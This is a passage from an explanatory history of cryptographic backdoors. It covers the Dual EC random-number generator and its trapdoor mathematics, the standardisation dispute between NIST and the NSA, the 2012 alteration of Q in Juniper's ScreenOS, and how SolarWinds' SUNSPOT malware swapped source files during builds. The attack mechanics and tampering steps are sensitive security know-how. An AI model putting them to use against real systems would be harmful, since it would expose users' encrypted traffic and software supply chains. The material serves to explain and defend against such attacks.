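Computers can quickly multiply a point by an enormous number by repeatedly doubling it. Nobody has published a practical way to reverse this on a large curve by finding *n* from Q and nQ. Cryptographers call this reversal the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and widely used signatures and key exchanges depend on its difficulty. On the small curve, anyone can look up *n* in the table, but the main curve for Dual EC, P-256, has about 10⁷⁷ points, too many to list in a table.

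### How one output gives away the next state

Dual EC uses two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret starting number, s0. If x(R) stands for the x-coordinate of a point R, the basic generator works like this:

1. It calculates the state s1 = x(s0·P).
2. It outputs x(s1·Q).
3. It calculates the next state, s2 = x(s1·P), and goes back to the second step with s2 in place of s1.

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = dQ. They see the first output, find a point with that x-coordinate and multiply it by *d*. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so d·(s1·Q) = s1·(d·Q) = s1·P. The x-coordinate of s1·P is s2, the generator's next state, so they can calculate every later output without learning s1.

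In an example on the small curve, Q = (5, 1) and d = 5, so P = 5Q = (9, 16). The user's secret starting number is s0 = 4. Then 4P = 20Q = Q, so s1 = 5. The output is the x-coordinate of 5Q, which is 9. The next state comes from 5P = 25Q = 6Q = (16, 13), so s2 = 16.

The observer sees only the 9. Two points have that x-coordinate, (9, 16) and (9, 1), and he can use either. Multiplying the first by 5 gives 25Q = 6Q = (16, 13), and multiplying the second by 5 gives 70Q = 13Q = (16, 4). Both have an x-coordinate of 16, which is the user's secret state. He then calculates 16Q = (10, 11) and predicts that the next output will be 10, and it is. (So small a curve makes a poor generator. This one goes on producing 10 for ever.)

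On P-256, the real generator discards the first two bytes of each 32-byte x-coordinate and outputs the other 30. The observer has to try all 65,536 values of the missing bytes. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, part of a website on the generator's history, explains that only about half of these values correspond to a point on the curve. The observer multiplies each of these points by *d* and checks which result correctly predicts the next bytes of output.

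Without *d*, the small amount of hidden output hardly matters. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) note in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that recovering *d* from P and Q would require a method that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in general. As far as anyone has publicly shown, then, only the owner of *d* can exploit the weakness, as long as they keep *d* secret and nobody changes the points.

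### Breaking real connections

An attack that works in theory can fail against real software if the software reveals too little output or reveals it too late. In 2014 Bernstein and colleagues and seven other researchers tested Dual EC inside TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They did not have the *d* for the standard's points, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with points whose *d* they knew.

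At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends a 28-byte random number unencrypted and uses other random numbers to create the secret key. With four bytes missing instead of two, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. The researchers' small cluster still needed at most 64 minutes to break a connection that used the Java version of BSAFE, a library from the American company RSA Security. The C version revealed more of each output, and breaking a connection that used it took under three seconds. For Microsoft's library, the attack took up to about three hours if the eavesdropper had recorded only one connection.

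Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA directorate responsible for protecting information, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to demonstrate the attack in real life with their own constants, and that none had done so. The researchers had posted their results in April.

The eavesdropper can record a connection without interfering with it, decrypt it years later and, as the NSA could with Lotus Notes, choose whose messages to open. But he can work out only the numbers generated after the one he sees. If the software generates its secret key before the number it reveals, he has to use a number from an earlier connection.

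### Into three standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for the US government's unclassified computer systems, and many private companies follow them too. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that NIST had approved only a few random-number generators, some with known design weaknesses, and wanted better ones. A banking-standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had been working on the subject since 1998, with little progress. NIST and the NSA both joined that work.

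NIST and the NSA each brought two generators to the project, and Dual EC was one of the NSA's. The resulting NIST standard named two NIST employees as authors, but not the NSA. One of the two, John Kelsey, confirmed in his slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), he admitted that NIST used to put co-authors from the NSA in the acknowledgements, which made it hard for readers to tell whether the agency had been involved.

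Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its rivals, so its supporters justified choosing it by arguing that its security rested on a well-known mathematical problem. NIST's staff specialised in other kinds of cryptography and could not easily judge this claim. In an internal draft that recommended Dual EC to very cautious designers, Kelsey added a note telling his colleagues "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asking someone who understood the attacks to check the passage.

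The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was meanwhile preparing a standard that did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which was based on the unfinished ANSI text and included the NSA's generator and constants. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. NIST followed in June 2006 with Special Publication 800-90, which offered Dual EC as one of four generators, and the banking committee approved the final ANSI text in 2007.

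### Objections before publication

Outside researchers found a fault unrelated to the constants. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that Dual EC's output was more biased than its supporters had said. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, improved his attack and called the generator insecure. The generator was revealing too much of each x-coordinate, and the obvious remedy was to discard far more than 16 bits. This would also have closed the backdoor, because an eavesdropper would have had far too many candidates to try, but NIST made no changes.

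Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, later examined the history for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He found that the NSA had said the remedy was unnecessary and that NIST had accepted this.

Even earlier, in October 2004, Kelsey had asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson answered that P was the curve's usual starting point and that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That means somebody had picked a secret number *e* and calculated Q = eP. Anyone who knows *e* can easily calculate *d*. On the small curve *e* is 4, since 4P = Q. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open procedure instead, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey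 said years later that he hadn't seen why this was significant.

In 2005 Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, told the banking committee how the attack worked. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices already using them to be eligible for certification, but thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey's slides call new, verifiably random points the "obvious choice". The committee instead made new points optional, because at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that the Defense Department had been using the original design and that NIST's staff had thought a backdoor unlikely.

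There is no sign in these exchanges that anyone at NIST knowingly helped the NSA weaken the standard. The NSA needed people who trusted its judgement on a subject they did not know well, and perhaps a few who agreed not to ask in public where Q came from.

### Certification and a reported payment

American agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so vendors that want to sell them encryption products submit those products to laboratories for certification. Vendors could follow the appendix and generate their own points, but NIST's rules allowed laboratories to certify Dual EC only with the NSA's points. According to an archived reference article, *Dual_EC_DRBG*, the developers of OpenSSL would have preferred their own points but used the NSA's for this reason.

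The rule was already in a draft from June 2004, before the option of new points existed, so it may have survived through carelessness. Either way, a company would lose its certificate if an engineer repaired the weakness. This meant that nobody had to lie to the engineer or intervene the way managers did at Crypto AG, where they had to overrule or dismiss engineers who repaired a weakness.

Certification did not guarantee that Dual EC worked. The certified version of OpenSSL failed its own self-test whenever a user switched Dual EC on, so Bernstein and colleagues guess that nobody ever used the generator in that version.

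Laboratories certified more than 50 cryptographic modules containing Dual EC. That figure overstates its use, because most of the modules also contained other generators and some used one of those by default (NIST, 2014). RSA Security's decision to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE mattered more, because customers who kept the default settings got it without choosing it.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA "categorically" denied that it had entered a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, but it did not deny the payment. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the company had stopped leading research on encryption and had relied on NIST and the NSA for guidance.

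According to the archived article, RSA decided to use the generator in 2004, two years before NIST's standard and a year before ISO's. If that is right, RSA chose an unusually slow generator while it was still a draft. Green allows in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that following a government standard could be innocent, but on that date RSA had no finished standard to follow. The money would explain the choice even if nobody at RSA knew about *d*.

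### The warning of 2007

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Ferguson and a colleague, Dan Shumow, gave a short talk called *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had replaced Q with a point they had chosen themselves and run the attack. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and they said they didn't know whether the designer knew the secret number, but they pointed out that anyone using Dual EC had to trust that the designer did not.

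Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had already described the attack in a patent application filed in January 2005, which covered both using the backdoor and avoiding it. American patent officials sent the application to the Defense Department, which decided that it need not stay secret. The full text appeared in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard. Brown later said he had expected publicity to make the standards bodies withdraw the default points.

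In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) brought the warning to a wider audience and advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and it kept Dual EC in the standard. Academic cryptographers assumed the matter was settled and nobody would use the generator, but products went on using it for six more years. A backdoor in a standard can evidently stay in use after someone publishes how it works, as long as the standards body does not withdraw the algorithm and vendors do not recheck their defaults.

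### Snowden's documents and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the news organisation ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. *The New York Times* wrote that NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness Microsoft's researchers had found. The agency had written the standard and promoted it internationally, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". The newspaper did not publish the memos.

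Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC, and RSA gave its customers the same advice on 19 September. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision, announced in Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015), omitted the generator.

The 2014 review concluded that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA. Felten reports that, according to a NIST employee, the staff had asked whether they thought Dual EC contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one. The committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST decided to name all NSA co-authors and to answer every public comment publicly. Kelsey thought such procedural changes might help but were mostly not enough,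 and put more hope in independent expertise and a different attitude to the NSA.

In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable". He was apologising for the years after the warning, and did not say whether the agency had known *d* all along.

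### Did the NSA know *d*?

Some *d* exists for any choice of P and Q on these curves, so its existence matters only if someone knows it. Nobody has published *d*, but this is weak evidence that nobody knows it, because an agency that had it would guard it closely and outsiders could not calculate it. The NSA could have generated Q from a private number and then destroyed the number, but it has offered no evidence that it did so, and outsiders could not check.

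Johnson's 2004 email is the best evidence from the time. Choosing Q as somebody's public key is how a designer would plant the backdoor, and it is hard to think of a good reason to forbid discussion of an open alternative. The memos reported in 2013 also suggest that the backdoor was deliberate, although the public has only journalists' descriptions of them. *SIGINT Enabling* shows that the agency had a budget for influencing such standards.

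Later changes also made the backdoor easier to use. The 2006 version allowed software to mix extra data into the generator's state before each request, which often prevented an eavesdropper from using an output to work out the next state. A revision in March 2007 added a calculation at the end of each request that made this possible again. The official purpose of the calculation was to protect the most recent random number if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues show that a simpler and more efficient change would have given that protection without repairing the backdoor.

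In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which would have lengthened the random numbers that TLS reveals and cut the work of a typical attack by a factor of about 65,000. The stated reason was a need for "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal did not define. Extended Random never became a standard, though BSAFE included it as an option. Either change could be innocent on its own, but together with the email they are harder to attribute to chance.

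George gave the fullest innocent explanation, saying that the NSA had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He also said he had told NIST that other users could choose their own constants. His account fits the request to certify existing devices, but not a payment of $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a commercial library, if Reuters was right about the deal. The Defense Department's use of the generator also doesn't count much against a backdoor, because the NSA could tolerate a "nobody but us" weakness, one that only it could exploit, in the department's equipment.

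Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that seems a fair reading. There is much less evidence about how often the agency used it. Felten also argued that such a trapdoor made all users, not only the agency's targets, less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services, since others might steal *d*.

### Constants that anyone can check

Generating Q by an open procedure would have removed the need to trust the NSA. The designer puts a published piece of text, called a seed, through a hash function, a public calculation whose result nobody can steer towards a chosen value. The designer uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q, or tries another seed if no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Q came from the seed. Cryptographers call such a constant verifiably random.

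To plant the backdoor, the designer has to choose the secret number *d* first and calculate Q from it. Generating Q with the hash function prevents this in practice, because even the designer would then have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find *d*. The designer must also not be free to choose P, since they could then calculate P = *d*Q after Q was fixed. Dual EC already met this condition, because P was the curve's usual starting point.

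A designer could still try many seeds in private and publish the one that suited him best. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) analyse this trick for a saboteur who secretly knows that some curves are weak, and find that the work required depends on what the public demands before accepting a curve. The trick would have been little help in choosing Q, because trying another seed makes *d* no easier to find.

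NIST's appendix described how to generate verifiable points and required software to check that any alternative points had been generated that way. It exempted the default points, which were the ones that needed checking. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used the procedure. To close the backdoor, NIST would have had to make verifiable points the default and accept them for certification. Each vendor would also have had to make sure its finished product still used the standard's Q, because anyone able to edit the product could replace it, as intruders later did at Juniper.

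## How intruders took over the weakness at Juniper

To exploit Dual EC with the standard's constants, an outsider would need the secret number *d*, which nobody has published. The people who broke into Juniper Networks in 2012 avoided this problem by replacing Q with a point of their own. They could do this because Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had built Dual EC into a popular line of firewalls in 2008. Several other changes in the same release together left the firewalls open to anyone who knew the secret behind Q.

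### What the firewalls did

A NetScreen device sat between an organisation's network and the internet. It combined a firewall, which controls what traffic may enter, with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites such as a head office and a branch. The devices ran an operating system called ScreenOS. Juniper bought NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) lists major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department among the customers.

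Two devices that open a VPN connection first agree on keys in an exchange of messages called a handshake. In the Diffie–Hellman method, each side picks a secret random number, calculates a public value from it and sends only that value. Each side then combines its secret number with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot calculate the shared secret, but one who learns either side's secret number can. Each side also sends a nonce, usually unencrypted, and ScreenOS used the same generator for its nonces and its secret numbers.

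### The changes of 2008

Checkoway and colleagues did not have Juniper's source code, so they reverse engineered dozens of versions of the devices' installed software (the firmware), translating it back into something a programmer can read. They traced the weakness to ScreenOS 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008. The previous version, 6.1, had used a conventional generator called X9.31.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
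|---|---|---|
| Source of new seeds for X9.31 | Randomness gathered by the device | Dual EC, with Juniper's own Q |
| How often X9.31 gets a new seed | Every 10,000 requests | Every request |
| Loop counter and output area | Separate from the reseeding routine | Shared with the reseeding routine |
| Bytes per request, and per nonce | 20 | 32 |
| Numbers prepared in advance | Diffie–Hellman secrets | Diffie–Hellman secrets and nonces |

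The new design looked safe on a quick reading. Dual EC would only supply seeds to X9.31, and the rest of the software would use what X9.31 produced. The attack on Dual EC needs its raw output, which an eavesdropper would never see. A programming error removed this protection:

1. The main routine sets a counter to 0 and calls a second routine to reseed X9.31.
2. The second routine puts 32 bytes from Dual EC into a shared area of memory and copies them to X9.31 as its new seed and key.
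3. It uses the same counter to keep its place while copying, and leaves it at 32.
4. The main routine should now overwrite the shared area with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, until the counter reaches 32. The counter is already at 32, so the routine finishes without running X9.31.
5. The rest of the software collects its random numbers from the shared area, which still holds the raw output of Dual EC.

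In version 6.1, only the main routine could change the counter. Version 6.2 reseeded on every request, so X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The error is hard to see. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine but missed it until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. A laboratory had also certified ScreenOS on the basis of X9.31 without noticing that it never ran.

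Even with raw output exposed, an eavesdropper had to see nearly all of one x-coordinate to mount an attack. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes to guess, or about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities. The 32-byte nonce contained all 30 bytes that Dual EC releases from one point, plus two bytes from the next point to test guesses against. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues report in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier version of the study, that this test usually leaves one to three candidates for the generator's state. The rules for the handshake allow nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and most devices in an internet-wide scan used 20. The researchers know of no cryptographic benefit to using more than 20. The longer nonce helped an eavesdropper much as the Extended Random proposal would have for web traffic.

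The last obstacle was the order in which the firewall generated its numbers, because an attacker who breaks Dual EC can predict only later output. ScreenOS put its Diffie–Hellman value before the nonce in the handshake, but it generated the nonce first. Otherwise, the nonce would not have exposed the session it was used in.

But ScreenOS 6.2 generated both kinds of number in advance and queued them, filling the nonce queue first. On a firewall with one VPN configuration, the first four outputs after start-up became nonces and the next two became Diffie–Hellman secrets. The first session therefore used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret. The software then refilled the queues with outputs 7 and 8, and the second session used outputs 2 and 6, so both sessions used a nonce generated before the secret.

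An eavesdropper who knew *d* could therefore decrypt a session from a recording of that session alone. He could use the nonce to recover the generator's state, then run the generator forward until it produced a secret number that matched the firewall's public value. Combining that number with the other side's public value would give him the shared secret, and from that he could derive the keys for the second stage of the handshake, which sets up the encryption of the traffic itself. The firewall's random numbers for the second stage came from the same generator, so he could predict those too.

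Some sessions were harder to decrypt. If many connections opened in quick succession, the queues ran empty and the firewall generated numbers as it needed them, starting with the secret and then the nonce. The eavesdropper then needed a nonce from an earlier session. Under the older version of the handshake protocol, a strong shared password also protected the connection, because the firewall used it to calculate the keys. The newer version was easier to exploit because it calculated the keys without the password.

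To test their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper firewall and put their own Q, whose *d* they knew, into its firmware. They also had to change a checksum and the expected answers in the generator's self-test. They set up three VPN configurations, connected to each with ordinary VPN software and recorded the traffic. They decrypted all three connections, each without packets from any other connection. One connection relied on a shared password under the older protocol, and to decrypt it the researchers used the password, which they already knew. A real eavesdropper would have had to guess it.

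The experiment shows that whoever chose Q could read the traffic. It cannot show whether anyone knew the *d* for Juniper's original Q, or whether Juniper's engineers understood what they had built. Some of the changes have innocent explanations. Checkoway and colleagues measured Dual EC as about 125 times slower than X9.31, so Juniper may have prepared nonces in advance to hide the delay, and the shared counter could be an ordinary programming mistake. It is harder to see why Juniper added Dual EC, since it already had an approved generator and never sought certification for the new one. Four of the changes were necessary for the attack (the new seed source, the constant reseeding, the shared counter and memory, and the longer nonce), and all four arrived in a single release. That is suspicious, but the programmers' reasons cannot be determined from the firmware alone.

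### A new Q and a hidden password

In 2012 somebody altered the source code of ScreenOS, and the first releases with the change came out in August and September of that year. Checkoway and colleagues found only two differences that mattered for the encryption: a new x-coordinate for Q, and new expected answers for the generator's self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper distributed the altered software as official releases for more than three years.

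Nobody could have detected the new Q by testing the firewalls from outside, because the output of Dual EC looks equally random with either point to anyone who doesn't know *d*. The Debian mistake also weakened keys, but it was much easier to detect because it left a pattern that researchers could observe.

Somebody also added an unrelated backdoor, a fixed password that gave full administrative control of a firewall to anyone who entered it with any username. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) explains that the password resembled the program's debugging text, presumably so that a programmer reading the code would overlook it. Sources disagree about when it was added. Checkoway and colleagues date the first release containing it to April 2013 and Rapid7 dates it to late 2013, while Bloomberg says the intruders added it in 2014. The firmware is better evidence than recollection, though the researchers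 warn that Juniper's own release dates are inconsistent.

In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper published an article about its use of Dual EC. It assured customers that ScreenOS had two safeguards, its own Q and the second generator. But the second generator was not running. Juniper's Q could protect customers only if nobody knew the matching *d*, and by then the firewalls were no longer using that Q.

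Juniper disclosed both backdoors on 17 December 2015. It said an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" and urged customers to install a new version at once. Outside experts told Reuters that a state or sophisticated criminals had probably planted the code (Fortune, 2015).

Juniper gave few details, so researchers compared the old and new firmware themselves. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a record of their conversations, describes how they noticed one large number that differed between the two versions. The number came directly after several constants of the P-256 curve, and a nearby error message referred to a self-test of an elliptic-curve random-number generator. They recognised Dual EC within two days. An employee of the security company Fox-IT said his team had found the password in six hours.

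Anybody could now use the password. A quick search by Rapid7 found about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted remote logins from the internet, though some may not have run an affected version. In October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to NIST's *CVE-2015-7755*. The entry doesn't identify who exploited it or when. Unlike the password, the new Q didn't let the researchers who found it in the firmware decrypt anything, because they didn't know its *d*.

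Juniper's emergency update removed the password and restored the original Q, but it left Dual EC and the faulty counter in place. Anyone who knew the original *d* would therefore have regained access to the traffic. Juniper committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

### What Bloomberg reported in 2021

The firmware shows what changed and roughly when. Most of what the public knows about who was responsible comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2021, which relied on unnamed sources and an internal Juniper document.

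A former senior American intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had insisted on Dual EC and, by 2008, had made it a condition for certain future contracts. Pentagon officials visited Juniper at least once a year to review planned upgrades. Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected Dual EC had a backdoor, and some of the engineers were worried, but the company added the generator to satisfy a large customer. The Defense Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

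Juniper has partly corroborated this account. Members of Congress wrote that the company had confirmed adding Dual EC "at the request of a customer", which it refused to name. The Pentagon's demand would explain why Juniper used an unpopular generator, but not why it changed Q. With its own Q, Juniper could not have had the generator certified. Juniper may have changed Q to keep the NSA out. If so, it could easily have proved this by using a verifiably random point, as Matthew Green noted on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015). Or somebody else may have supplied the point.

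Bloomberg bases its account of the intrusion on the internal document, which its reporters saw, and on two people involved in Juniper's investigation. These sources attribute the new Q to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In 2012 the group stole a copy of the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It returned soon afterwards, reached a server on which Juniper prepared new releases, and changed the code there. Juniper noticed the theft but took it for an attempt to steal trade secrets, and played down the incident in its reports to the FBI and the Defense Department. Bloomberg's sources say the group came back in 2014 to add the password.

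This is fairly good evidence that Juniper's investigators blamed APT 5. Outsiders cannot check whether the investigators were right, because neither Juniper nor Mandiant, the firm it hired to help, has published the findings. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. Juniper has said only that it believed the intruders were a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit".

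Nobody has proved that the intruders knew the *d* for their new point, either. The simplest explanation is that they picked *d* first, since they would have had little reason to install a point they could not use. But Juniper told customers that they had no way to find out whether anyone had decrypted their VPN traffic, and as of 2021 no victim other than Juniper was publicly known.

### What Congress asked

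In June 2020 three senators and 13 members of the House asked Juniper how an algorithm designed by the NSA had got into its products and how unknown parties had later changed the key, as Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability* reports. Juniper confirmed in its reply (Juniper Networks, 2020) that the intruders had been able to read and change the ScreenOS source code and had bypassed the measures protecting it. Its general counsel wrote that the company relied heavily on NIST's standards and that other major firms had used Dual EC too, but he did not explain how Juniper had generated Q.

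After the SolarWinds intrusion became public, members of Congress wrote to the NSA with seven questions, which are listed in *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the office of Rep. Stephen F. Lynch. They asked whether the NSA had known of a backdoor in Dual EC when it submitted the generator to NIST. They also asked whether it had asked Juniper to include Dual EC, values of P and Q different from NIST's, or Extended Random. Other questions covered the agency's legal authority to hide weaknesses in government standards and who would have to approve such an effort.

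The members also wanted a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2018. The agency now says it cannot find the report, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*.

The most important unanswered question is whether anyone knew the *d* behind Juniper's original Q. If someone did, the firewalls had been open to that party since 2008, and the intruders took over a working backdoor. If nobody did, Juniper had installed everything a backdoor needed except a key, and the intruders supplied one. Checkoway and colleagues think that Juniper's internal emails, its record of code changes and its engineers' memories might help settle what happened in 2008, but Juniper has refused to provide further details.

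### Can a weakness stay exclusive?

In a case like Dual EC, the NSA's idea of a weakness that "nobody but us" can exploit depends on the agency keeping *d* secret and on nobody else being able to replace Q.

There is no public evidence that the first assumption failed at Juniper, which would have required an outsider to steal *d*. Agencies sometimes lose secrets, and other intelligence services learned to read Crypto AG's machines, but a single number is easier to guard than a cipher design that dozens of people have handled.

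The second assumption was false. Even if an agency had known the original *d* and guarded it perfectly, the intruders would not have needed to steal it, because they could change Q in Juniper's source code. Once a customer installed the altered release, the agency's *d* would have stopped working on that firewall and the intruders' own value would have worked instead. ImperialViolet compares this to breaking in and changing the locks. The mathematics behind Dual EC remained sound, but it guaranteed only that no one except whoever had chosen the current Q could exploit the weakness.

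An agency in that position might well have noticed that it could no longer decrypt the traffic, and it could hardly have warned Juniper without explaining how it knew. There is no evidence that this happened, but the party best placed to detect a takeover of secret access has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Juniper's letter to Congress gives defenders of exclusive access their best reply, although Juniper opposes compulsory backdoors. Juniper wrote that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by the use of Dual_EC_DRBG". An intruder who can rewrite a firewall's source code can add any weakness he likes. The hidden password supports this, since it had nothing to do with Dual EC and went unnoticed for at least about two years. On this argument, Juniper's real failure was letting intruders into its source code, and a product without an exclusive weakness would have been no safer.

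Green told CyberScoop that Juniper's statement was technically true but missed the broader point, because the intruders apparently used their access to modify the algorithm and spy through it. Checkoway and colleagues add that an attacker who wants this kind of access to a product without such a mechanism must usually make extensive changes, which increases the risk of discovery. The password weakens that argument a little, since it was a small change that created a new backdoor, but that backdoor was much cruder. Intruders had to log in to each firewall to use it, which left a record unless they deleted it, and anyone else who discovered the password could do the same. The new Q let the intruders decrypt recorded traffic without touching the firewall. To get that from ScreenOS 6.1, they would have had to replace the generator and lengthen the nonces themselves. Juniper had already made both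 changes in 2008, so its statement is right about the break-in but not about what the intruders gained from it.

Protecting the constant better might work, but any check would have to be somewhere the intruders could not reach, such as in separate hardware or with an outside inspector who knew the correct Q. ScreenOS checked its generator against stored answers, and the intruders changed those too. We cannot tell from one case how often better precautions would fail. Even with them, exclusivity would depend both on the agency keeping a secret and on the vendor keeping intruders out of every release, or at least catching them quickly. Juniper took more than three years to find a changed number in its own source code.

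## Compromise of a build system: SolarWinds

The intruders who broke into SolarWinds altered a copy of the company's source code while its machines were turning that copy into finished software, then put the original back. They didn't change the stored source code, so a programmer couldn't have found the alteration by reading it. Juniper's intruders did change the stored code, and someone reading it closely found the change in 2015.

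SolarWinds, a company based in Texas, makes Orion, software that monitors and manages the devices on an organisation's network. Orion was attractive to spies because it already ran inside the networks they wanted to enter, including those of many US federal agencies.

### From source code to a signed update

A software company typically produces an update in five steps:

1. Programmers save their source code in a repository, a shared store that records each change and who made it. Colleagues can review the changes there.
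2. A build server copies the current source code from the repository.
3. A program called a compiler translates the copy into a form that computers can run.
4. The company packages and signs the result.
5. Customers download the package, and their computers check the signature.

Reviewers read the code in the repository, and customers' computers check the finished package, but nobody normally checks the build server's temporary copy of the source code. If an intruder changes that copy just before the compiler reads it, the finished package contains the change. The company then signs the package, and the signature is valid.

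FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public account of the operation, found that one tampered Orion file carried SolarWinds' own digital signature, dated 24 March 2020.

### From the break-in to the disclosure

In January 2021 SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. A few months later SolarWinds reported that the intruders had used compromised credentials to study its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, therefore dates the breach to as early as January 2019.

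| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders gain access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting the backdoor |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download tampered updates |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| November 2020 | FireEye finds the first evidence of the campaign |
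| 12 and 13 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack, and FireEye publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2021 | The US government names Russia's foreign intelligence service |

SolarWinds does not know how the intruders first got in. It thinks they most likely exploited an undiscovered flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee. It also found signs that the intruders had collected files containing source code for Orion and other products.

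According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds shipped the intruders' October 2019 test code to customers in an Orion update, and nobody raised an alarm. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* says the tests continued through November. By the time the intruders inserted a working backdoor, they had good reason to think it would also reach customers undetected.

### SUNSPOT, the program on the build server

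The intruders automated the tampering with a program now known as SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses a copy that investigators found on a build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds had hired, describes how it worked:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did. Every second, it checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running.
2. When it found the tool running, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the job was an Orion build.
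3. If so, it calculated a fingerprint of one particular source file (a short number that changes if the file does) and compared it with the value the intruders expected.
4. If the two matched, it saved a copy of the original file and put a version containing the backdoor in its place.
5. The compiler read the altered file. Once the build tool had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the spare copy.

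Much of SUNSPOT's design kept builds from failing, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. The fingerprint check prevented a swap if a developer had edited the chosen file, since the intruders' older version might no longer have worked with the rest of Orion. A second fingerprint confirmed that SUNSPOT had decrypted the replacement file correctly. The intruders also put markers around their additions to stop the compiler from printing warnings about them.

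The attackers also gave SUNSPOT a safe way to shut down. Killing it in the middle of a swap could have left the source code half altered, so when signaled to stop, it would finish any swap in progress and then exit. It kept an encrypted log of its errors in a file that looked like it belonged to VMware, an unrelated software product.

Because of these precautions, an ordinary edit to one file would have stopped the tampering until the intruders prepared a new replacement. The intruders therefore had to keep up with changes made by developers who didn't know about the intrusion.

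### What SUNBURST did on a customer's network

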